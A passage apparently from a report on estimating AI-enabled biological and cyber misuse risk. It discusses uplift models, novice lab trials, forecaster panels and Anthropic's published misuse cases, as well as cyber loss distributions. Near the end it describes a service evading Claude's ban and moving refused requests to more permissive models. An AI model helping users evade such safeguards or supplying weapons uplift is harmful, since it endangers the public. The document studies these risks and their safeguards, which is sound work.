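The evidence is best for the number of people. Righetti estimated it by scaling US degree statistics up to the world and subtracting people who could not afford the equipment.

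Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed. Success also depends on how long attackers persist. Righetti estimates that about half give up each time the effort required doubles, so only 8% of those willing to spend a month would carry on for a year. Yet in a survey of experts and forecasters, the typical answers implied that this persistent minority would account for most of the successes among science graduates. AI would therefore have to speed up novices in their first three to six months to raise the whole group's success rate by much.

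An attacker who can make a virus in a well-run laboratory may still be unable to obtain materials, be caught or bungle the release. (The published table labels the row for these obstacles as the share who "would still be caught", but its figures are success rates.) Righetti used other difficult crimes as a guide. Terrorists succeeded in 45% of 581 recorded attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All but five of 23 elaborate heists succeeded, but only two of 32 post-war plots against US presidents injured their target. Because these rates vary so much, the estimate depends heavily on the modeller's judgement.

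The number of people who would try is even harder to estimate. Righetti found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which implies about 0.01 per million a year. If such attempts were as common as plots against US presidents, the rate would be nearly 0.1. Public records also miss plots that the police stop quietly. The records show about one US incident involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

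Righetti based the final input on natural epidemics. Most of the sources he compared gave an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that killed more than 100 million people lowered this to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. He chose a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths, which gives little weight to an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19.

The scenario with capable AI is based on two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points, which takes their success rate in the table from 1% to 11%. In a separate exercise, security experts give graduates' AI-assisted attack plans an average score of seven out of nine, compared with 3.5 for teams using only the internet in a 2023 study. The other changes in the table are Righetti's own assumptions, such as more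 people trying because they think they have a better chance.

| Result | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, capable AI | Reviewers, baseline | Reviewers, capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

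The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are graduates and others who are much less likely to try than biology PhDs. Based on the table's central estimates, PhDs account for about 70% of expected releases in the baseline and less than a fifth with capable AI.

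Without the assumption about willingness, the chance of an epidemic with capable AI would be about 40% lower, and no test of an AI system can show whether that assumption is right. Its effect also depends on the assumption about skill. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness is raised to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both are raised.

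Righetti also considered AI that helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. This raises the annual chance of an epidemic only slightly, to 1.3%, but raises expected deaths to 52,000 because each epidemic is deadlier. At Righetti's exchange rate between deaths and money, the increase over the baseline is equivalent to about $440 billion. That meets the thresholds for both deaths and financial damage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whereas the earlier scenario meets only the threshold for deaths.

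The reviewers were six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records. Their medians were similar to Righetti's or somewhat lower, but they had read a draft of his reasoning and estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had forecast independently. Individual estimates also varied widely, and some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap.

### Why the published figures do not multiply

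Multiplying the table's 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice the published 2,000. With capable AI, the same calculation gives about 26,000 instead of 14,000. Rounding explains little of the gap. The published results are medians, but the 2.5 million appears to be a mean, which a few very large epidemics pull upwards. A log-normal distribution with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million has a mean of about 2.7 million and a median of 1 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500, much closer to the published 2,000.

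The same mixture appears elsewhere in the model. Righetti puts the number of people who could carry out an attack today at 22,000, 100,000 and 49,000 in the three groups. These add up to 171,000, but the published total is 89,000. The success rate outside the laboratory for graduates is 33% in one table and 26% in others, roughly the mean and the median of the same range.

The difference matters because "expected deaths" normally means the mean. If the baseline results follow a log-normal distribution with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000, their mean is about 9,000 deaths a year, more than four times the published median. A government comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save should use the mean. On the model's assumptions, the headline figures understate expected deaths.

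### Nine kinds of cyber attack

Modellers of cyber attacks can take many of their baseline figures from real crimes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, sets out a general procedure for estimating how AI changes such a baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that procedure to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with data theft, ransomware and infrastructure sabotage in between.

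For each scenario, they assumed a world where AI gives attackers little or no help and estimated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and financial damage. They divided the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network and moving through it. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds.

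Next they estimated uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with their previous tools. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair. The modellers ranked the problems by difficulty and asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems up to a given level.

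SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered these questions in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert, all with ranges and reasons, so the experts covered only one, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, each a version of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional profile. A human expert then checked their answers for implausible values.

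Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a step would succeed were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the model multiplied its inputs, so the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

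In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained these partly by saying that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean even if the typical attack stays the same, so the apparent fall in risk in those two scenarios may be due as much to the method as to AI.

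Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which attacks or defences deserve attention first. Even these comparisons need care when a difference comes from the simulated experts' ranges rather than their views about AI.

### Probabilities in place of cut-offs

Most AI companies decide whether a model needs more safeguards by checking whether it has reached a stated level of capability, without estimating expected harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) objects that such cut-offs give a yes-or-no answer to a question about probability. Many also depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Some compare each new model with earlier AI systems, so the danger can grow in steps that each look small.

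A few companies have been more precise. The developer Magic set one of its cut-offs at a tenfold drop in the cost to an expert attacker of finding unknown flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a cut-off at doubled productivity on important hacking tasks, but the company later dropped it.

Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks instead. Each node represents an uncertain quantity, and an arrow between two nodes means that the probabilities for one depend on the other. Evidence about one node then changes the probabilities at connected nodes.

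Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-automated messages, about the same as for messages by human experts, while 12% clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. On those figures, the expected click rate for the new model is about 25%. The model then passes a test that 90% of expert-level models and 20% of weaker ones would pass. This result raises the chance that the model is expert-level to 66% and its expected click rate to 40%, whereas a yes-or-no cut-off would record only that it passed.

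Analysts can also work backwards by supposing that a disaster has happened and finding which causes become more probable. Or they can vary one input at a time to learn which capability or defence matters most.

Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static for fast-changing systems, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. But Monte Carlo simulation doesn't always need such data, and it can be combined with a Bayesian network. Righetti ran simulations on inputs that were largely judgements. In SaferAI's cyber models, a Bayesian network describes how the quantities depend on one another, and Monte Carlo sampling computes the results.

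Their own example, AI-assisted phishing, also shows how hard the inputs are to obtain. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but these totals don't show how much of the increase was due to AI. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a network becomes obsolete unless somebody keeps supplying data and reviewing its structure. They propose no definitive threshold, and they think society rather than statisticians should choose the probability that acts as a trigger, meaning a result agreed in advance that sets off a policy measure.

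### Where the models break

Multiplying the average success rates for each step of an attack can badly underestimate risk when the same people tend to succeed at every step. If an attack has ten independent steps and every attacker has an even chance at each, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But suppose a tenth of the attackers are highly skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed about 46% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but about one attempt in 28 succeeds, and skilled attackers make nearly all of the successful attempts.

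Both sets of modellers try to allow for this. Murray and colleagues asked experts for the chance of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. They also drew all the inputs in each simulation from the same expert, so that one person's optimism or pessimism carried through the whole calculation. Righetti reasoned that anyone able to make a virus is probably more competent than the average would-be terrorist, so he raised the chance of success outside the laboratory. He settles on 50% in the text, but his main table uses 33% for everyone except PhDs. Using 50% would make an epidemic with capable AI about 40% more likely.

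The input to the cyber models also stops changing once an AI system can solve the hardest problem in a benchmark, even if further progress would let attackers do much more damage. The models' "current" setting already describes an earlier generation of AI systems. In October 2025 the best score was 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold eleven months later. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although phishing was the scenario with the largest estimated uplift.

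Attackers can also change their route. The ransomware group Cl0p is known for both stealing and encrypting its victims' files, but it now increasingly just steals them. In a model of a single route, a safeguard that halves the chance of one step halves the risk, but the real benefit is smaller if some attackers switch to another route. Because Righetti's model covers a single route, it may also understate the total risk AI adds. The capabilities that help a lone attacker could also help larger groups or people seeking other weapons.

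Entirely new kinds of attack are harder to estimate, because nobody attempts them today. Their baseline frequency is therefore zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. Murray and colleagues say that such unforeseen attacks would need a different kind of model. Their estimates also leave out new defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Righetti's scenarios likewise describe the risk before any new safeguards. Both sets of figures are therefore better for judging the value of safeguards than for predicting what will happen.

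Each model's estimates are very uncertain, even for the route it covers. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with capable AI spans a factor of about 250, or more than two severity bands. The top of his range for the baseline chance of an epidemic, 1.4% a year, is higher than his central estimate with capable AI. The ratio between the risks with and without capable AI is somewhat less uncertain, because the chance that a release causes an epidemic and the number of deaths per epidemic are the same in both scenarios and cancel out. But a government deciding how much to spend on a safeguard needs to know the absolute risk as well as the ratio.

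The upper ends of the ranges may still be too low, because Murray and colleagues modelled damage per attack with a fixed maximum and asked experts about average damage rather than the chance of an extreme loss. They acknowledge that this damage probably has a heavy tail and recommend modelling the tail separately. Nuclear safety analysis was also least accurate for the largest losses.

### What explicit numbers are good for

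The modellers reply that uncertainty exists whether or not anybody writes it down, and that numbers help experts find where they disagree. This has already happened on a small scale. Righetti's forecasters gave about three times his estimate of how likely science graduates were to attempt an attack, but largely agreed with him about laboratory success. In the ransomware study, experts differed much more about the number of attackers and the damage they do than about whether each step would succeed. The data most worth collecting would be on the points where the experts disagreed most.

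Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a "significant" increase can be consistent with almost any outcome. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in cyber damage and annual losses barely change, analysts know they need to review the model.

This is a good argument for modelling cyber crime, which produces new losses every year. It is much weaker for modelling epidemics started by lone attackers. If the true annual chance of such an epidemic were either 0.15% or 1.05%, it would take about 330 years without one to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Some inputs are easier to check. For example, a laboratory trial can measure how many novices succeed with AI, but not how many people would try to start an epidemic.

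## Biological misuse: updating without a record of attacks

Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that analysts cannot estimate the frequency of large ones by counting. To estimate how AI changes the danger, they rely on indirect evidence: trials of what people can do with AI, tests of the AI systems themselves, predictions from panels of forecasters, and AI companies' observations of what their users attempt. All of this evidence is several steps removed from an actual epidemic, so it is hard to decide how much it should change an estimate.

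### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 76 could use the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

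For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

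The results on individual tasks look slightly better for AI. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five, and the widest gap, 68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

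The trial turned out to be too small for such a hard set of tasks. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rate in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing.

The result is evidence against very large effects. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about ten percentage points in favour of the internet group to about seven in favour of the AI group. That excludes the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario with capable AI, although the scenario concerns a longer and more complete test.

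Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Other features made it harder. Participants could not ask anyone for help, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to interpret. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

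### Good answers on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when the task is to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices using language models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

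That multiple is large partly because the starting point was low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, gives the rise as roughly 5% to 17%, a ratio closer to 3.4 on those rounded figures. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice sets. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. Even so, a threefold or fourfold improvement on written tests is very different from the laboratory result.

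Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practising or watching others. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

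Novices also failed to use the models' full capabilities in the computer-based study. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Better models might change little if the main barrier in the laboratory was a lack of hands-on skill, but they might remove the barrier if it was bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to work out which explanation was right. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the participants' laboratory notebooks.

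One step required no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right materials and method for one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most failures seemed to have happened at the laboratory bench.

However, many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. Their success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

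The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle poorly written questions much better.

If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The figure of 25 is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. The calculation covers only one of the three core tasks, and 17 of the 29 who chose correctly still failed. Bad advice therefore accounts for part of the null result, and a repeat of the trial with newer models could find a larger effect.

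Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience to stop attackers, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this view, as more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence.

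### Updating by odds

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is simplest when written in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The claim becomes more probable if the ratio is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1. If a claim has a 20% chance of being true, its odds are 0.25. Evidence that is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false raises the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

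Take the claim that AI doubled the novices' odds of success. If it had, a trial of this size would still have missed the effect 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would have found no significant benefit at least 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.67. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a 40% chance. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.28 and the new probability about 22%. (The actual counts tell somewhat more strongly against an effect than these figures do, because the AI group had fewer successes.)

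The reanalysis leaves the trial's finding about the 2025 models intact but weakens any inference from them to newer models. Either a lack of practical skill or faulty advice would have led to failure in 2025, so failure alone could not favour one explanation over the other. The notebooks could help distinguish them, because people would be much more likely to choose the wrong materials if their advice was bad.

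### Two panels of forecasters

We could know how AI affects laboratory success and still not know how often somebody will cause an epidemic. In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to connect the two using conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely an event is if a stated result occurs.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, one of the capabilities that raised the median expert's forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% a year was matching a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to several teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best of them by April 2025.

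The experts thought that two measures together could remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that their median forecast was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, but 0.4% if both measures were also in place. AI companies would have to keep their models proprietary and protect them against attempts to get round their safeguards, and firms selling synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders.

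The second study collected predictions about Active Site's trial before the results were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 generalist forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median participant expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The generalists came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest out, with 30% and 40%. Expertise in biology evidently did not help people predict what novices could do.

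This panel also put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants learned the trial's results and forecast again, and their median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.7% if a quarter of the AI group succeeded while the internet group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

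The table converts all these changes into factors by which the odds rose or fell.

| Panel | New information or supposition | Annual risk | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later panel | The trial's actual result | 0.3% → 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Later panel | 25% of novices succeed with AI | 0.3% → 0.7% | 2.3 |
| Later panel | 50% of novices succeed | 0.3% → 1.3% | 4.4 |
| 2025 experts | AI matches top virologists on the test | 0.3% → 1.5% | 5.1 |
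| 2025 experts | AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 0.3% → 1.25% | 4.2 |
| 2025 experts | The same, with both safeguards | 0.3% → 0.4% | 1.3 |

The factor of 0.67 is less precise than it looks. If the researchers rounded both medians to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, the true factor could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1. Only 26 of the 65 participants lowered their forecasts, while 30 kept them and nine raised them, so the typical participant did not change their forecast even though the median fell. The factor matches the one calculated above for a doubling of the odds of success only by coincidence, since that calculation concerned novices in a laboratory and this one concerns outbreaks.

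The factors above 1 are harder to interpret. Bayes's rule is ordinarily applied to evidence that reveals something about the world without changing it, as a thermometer reveals a fever. The actual trial provided evidence of this kind, because the 2025 models already existed and the danger they posed did not change when Hong and colleagues published.

A hypothetical trial in which half of novices succeed would be different, because it would require more capable models than those of 2025. The forecast of 1.3% therefore reflects two changes. People would learn from the result that laboratory work is a weaker barrier than they had thought, and the more capable models would let more people attempt an attack. Hiding the result would not reduce the risk added by these models, but safeguards on them might.

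For the same reason, analysts should not multiply these factors together. If a model matched top virologists and also helped half of novices succeed, multiplying would raise the odds by 5.1 × 4.4, taking the probability from 0.3% to about 6% a year. But the two suppositions describe much the same capability, so this would count it twice.

### Why the forecast stayed near 0.3%

A forecaster who puts a risk at 0.3% now, but at 1.5% if some condition holds, should move to about 1.5% on learning that it does. AI had already matched the virologists when the later panel made its first forecasts, yet the panel's median was still 0.3%.

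The wording of the questions does not explain this. The first study's question covered epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The second study's question also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, and it expressly included accidental releases. The broader definition should have produced a higher forecast.

The panels contained different people, and the second had a larger share of generalists. That probably explains only a little, because the generalists in the first study gave answers similar to those of the experts.

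Safeguards may explain more. Companies had begun to strengthen them, and Zhang and colleagues note that uplift trials were one reason Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection in 2025. If the later panel took such measures into account, 0.3% would be fairly close to the 0.4% the earlier experts gave with safeguards in place. But the 0.4% forecast also assumed compulsory screening by suppliers of genetic material, so company safeguards alone would presumably have reduced the risk less.

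The experts may also have read more into the condition when they thought it was years away. Someone imagining an AI that rivals top virologists in the 2030s may imagine one that is also better at many other things. When a model passed the test in 2025, it lacked some of those other abilities, so the test score was a weaker sign of danger than the experts had supposed.

The later panel's answers suggest that conditional forecasts are unstable. Before the trial, its median participant expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%. When participants were asked to suppose that 25% succeeded in a repeat, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. Part of the difference may be that they had originally expected more success without AI as well, so the hypothetical result implied a larger uplift from AI than they had expected. But asking people to imagine a striking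 result may also raise their estimates.

The two studies do not show which of these explanations matters most. A government could reasonably use 0.2% to 1.5% as a working range for the annual risk, but it should not treat the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% as a precise measurement. The 15 participants who predicted the trial best gave even lower estimates, which fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their accuracy about novices in a laboratory is some reason to trust their estimates of outbreak risk, although that risk also depends on attackers' intentions and on how a disease spreads.

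The panel's near-term forecasts now look too low. After learning the results, participants expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to mistakes that newer models no longer make.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

One objection to this approach is that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training may lack only one or two skills, so a little help could be enough, while a novice needs help with almost everything. Skilled people are also better at recognising a wrong answer. On this view, experts would benefit from a new model long before novices did, and a trial of novices would reveal the risk too late.

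The trial is consistent with this argument but does not test it. The AI group got further through the tasks without completing more of them, as one would expect if AI removed some obstacles and left others. People who had already overcome the remaining obstacles might have finished. On the one task where they could check, Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI, but everyone in the trial was close to a beginner.

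One reason to study novices is that they far outnumber experts. In Righetti's model, the share of expected releases that comes from biology PhDs shrinks as AI makes other people capable, so uplift for experts matters most in the near term and uplift for novices matters more later. The model doesn't cover the danger from teams of experts who design something new, and a trial of novices provides very little evidence about them.

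Righetti accepts that the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat and wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts. These would be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work would need closer supervision. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The companies released four new frontier models while it was running, so by the time its results were published, they applied to an earlier generation.

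Sceptics also object that studies of uplift exaggerate the importance of knowledge. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. It cites an experiment at RAND in which 45 people with varying expertise worked in groups on plans for a biological attack. Groups with a language model and the internet did not score significantly higher than groups with the internet alone.

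That experiment used models that are now several generations old, and it scored written plans, which is where AI has since improved most. The argument about the chain is less dated. An attacker must also want to cause an epidemic, obtain materials, avoid arrest and start an outbreak that can sustain itself. If AI helps with only one step, the overall risk cannot rise by a larger factor than the chance of success at that step. Tripling novices' success rate in the laboratory would at most triple the number of outbreaks they cause, as long as the number who try stays the same. This limits how much the risk can increase, but the risk may not have been small to begin with.

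### What Anthropic found among its own users

Trials and forecasts leave out what people are already doing with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform.

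The first case involved a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work at a military research institute on how a mosquito-borne virus could be made more transmissible. In the second case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, Opus 5, one of the company's more capable models, took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

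The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. All five projects could have had legitimate purposes, including vaccines and new painkillers. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names and countries partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. The headline is more alarming than Anthropic's own conclusion that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

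The cases should raise the estimated odds of an attack only slightly. Virologists all over the world study dangerous viruses, and many scientists use AI. Anthropic would probably have found users like these whether or not any government was preparing a weapon, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. The cases were also a selection of the most notable activity Anthropic had found, so they can't be used to estimate how common such work is.

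These cases do provide evidence on the dispute about novices and experts. Skilled researchers with laboratory access wanted help from advanced AI enough to conceal their identities and locations. How much they gained is less clear. In the bird flu case, filters stopped the researcher from using the stronger models for this work, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones provided mostly clerical help. The model helped more with the pox virus application, supplying the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments, although that project aimed to weaken a virus.

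The cases are most informative about safeguards. The experts who forecast 0.4% assumed that companies could prevent misuse fairly reliably. Anthropic's filters worked in the areas they were built to cover. But the service in the first case regained access within days of being banned, and it began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The filters let most of the toxin research through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons and cannot reliably identify a scientist's intentions. Anthropic concluded that developers should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

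## Cyber attacks: a long loss record and a fast-moving capability

Unlike biological misuse, cyber attacks have a long record of losses. Criminals break into organisations every day, and researchers and insurers have recorded how much data or money was lost for more than two decades. If the continuity assumption holds for any hazard linked to AI, it should hold for this one. But nearly all of the record predates AI systems that can carry out a long attack by themselves, so future losses may not follow the same pattern.

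### How quickly losses thin out

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States between 2000 and 2008, and measured each by the number of identities lost. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent α of 0.7 ± 0.1, so events ten times as large were about a fifth as common.

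The number of incidents grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the proportion of large thefts to small ones stayed the same, and it was similar across companies, schools, governments and medical institutions. Maillart and Sornette inferred that once intruders are inside an organisation, taking many identities is little harder than taking a few. The stable proportion is good evidence for the continuity assumption, because the level of attacker activity changed greatly over the same period.

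Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, examined 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015. A log-normal distribution best fitted the full range of breach sizes, although they could not distinguish its tail from the earlier power law. They found no growth in the size or frequency of breaches, even among those exposing at least 500,000 records.

Industry reports at the time had described dramatic increases. The figures in one, once an error was corrected, implied that the number of exposed records had risen by 282% in a year. Edwards and colleagues simulated a world with no underlying trend and found a rise that large in 17.6% of year-to-year changes. A single year's total, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether the danger is growing.

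Stolen records are an imperfect measure of harm. Edwards and colleagues cite a formula in which the cost of a breach grows with the number of records raised to the power 0.76, so a breach ten times as large costs less than six times as much. Under that formula, an α of 0.7 for identities becomes 0.7 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.92, for money. The average loss is finite only if α is above 1, so this estimate still implies an infinite average, but its margin of error now includes 1.

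Direct records of financial loss are patchier. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events, only 3,792 of which included both a loss and company details. It concluded that losses were generally of the infinite-mean type, across industries and kinds of incident. For malicious data breaches, the average loss was $24.9 million and the median was $530,000. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two other studies that put α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7.

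The largest recent collection comes from insurers. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 US claims for incidents between 2019 and 2025, and bases its distribution of losses on 24,873 of them. Half of these losses exceeded $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000, and one in 40 exceeded $5 million. The last two figures imply an α of about 0.8. The true value may be lower, because policy limits cut off some of the largest losses.

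Between 2019 and 2024, the median loss rose by 80% and the thresholds for the largest 10% and 2.5% of losses more than doubled, while consumer prices rose by about 23%. The 2.5% threshold grew more slowly than the 10% threshold, so the ratio between them fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

### NotPetya and the top of the curve

The most expensive events hit many organisations at once, usually through software they share. In Verizon's data, only 2% of claims involved malware or serious faults in widely used software, but one in 40 of these exceeded $100 million, 20 times the rate for claims in general.

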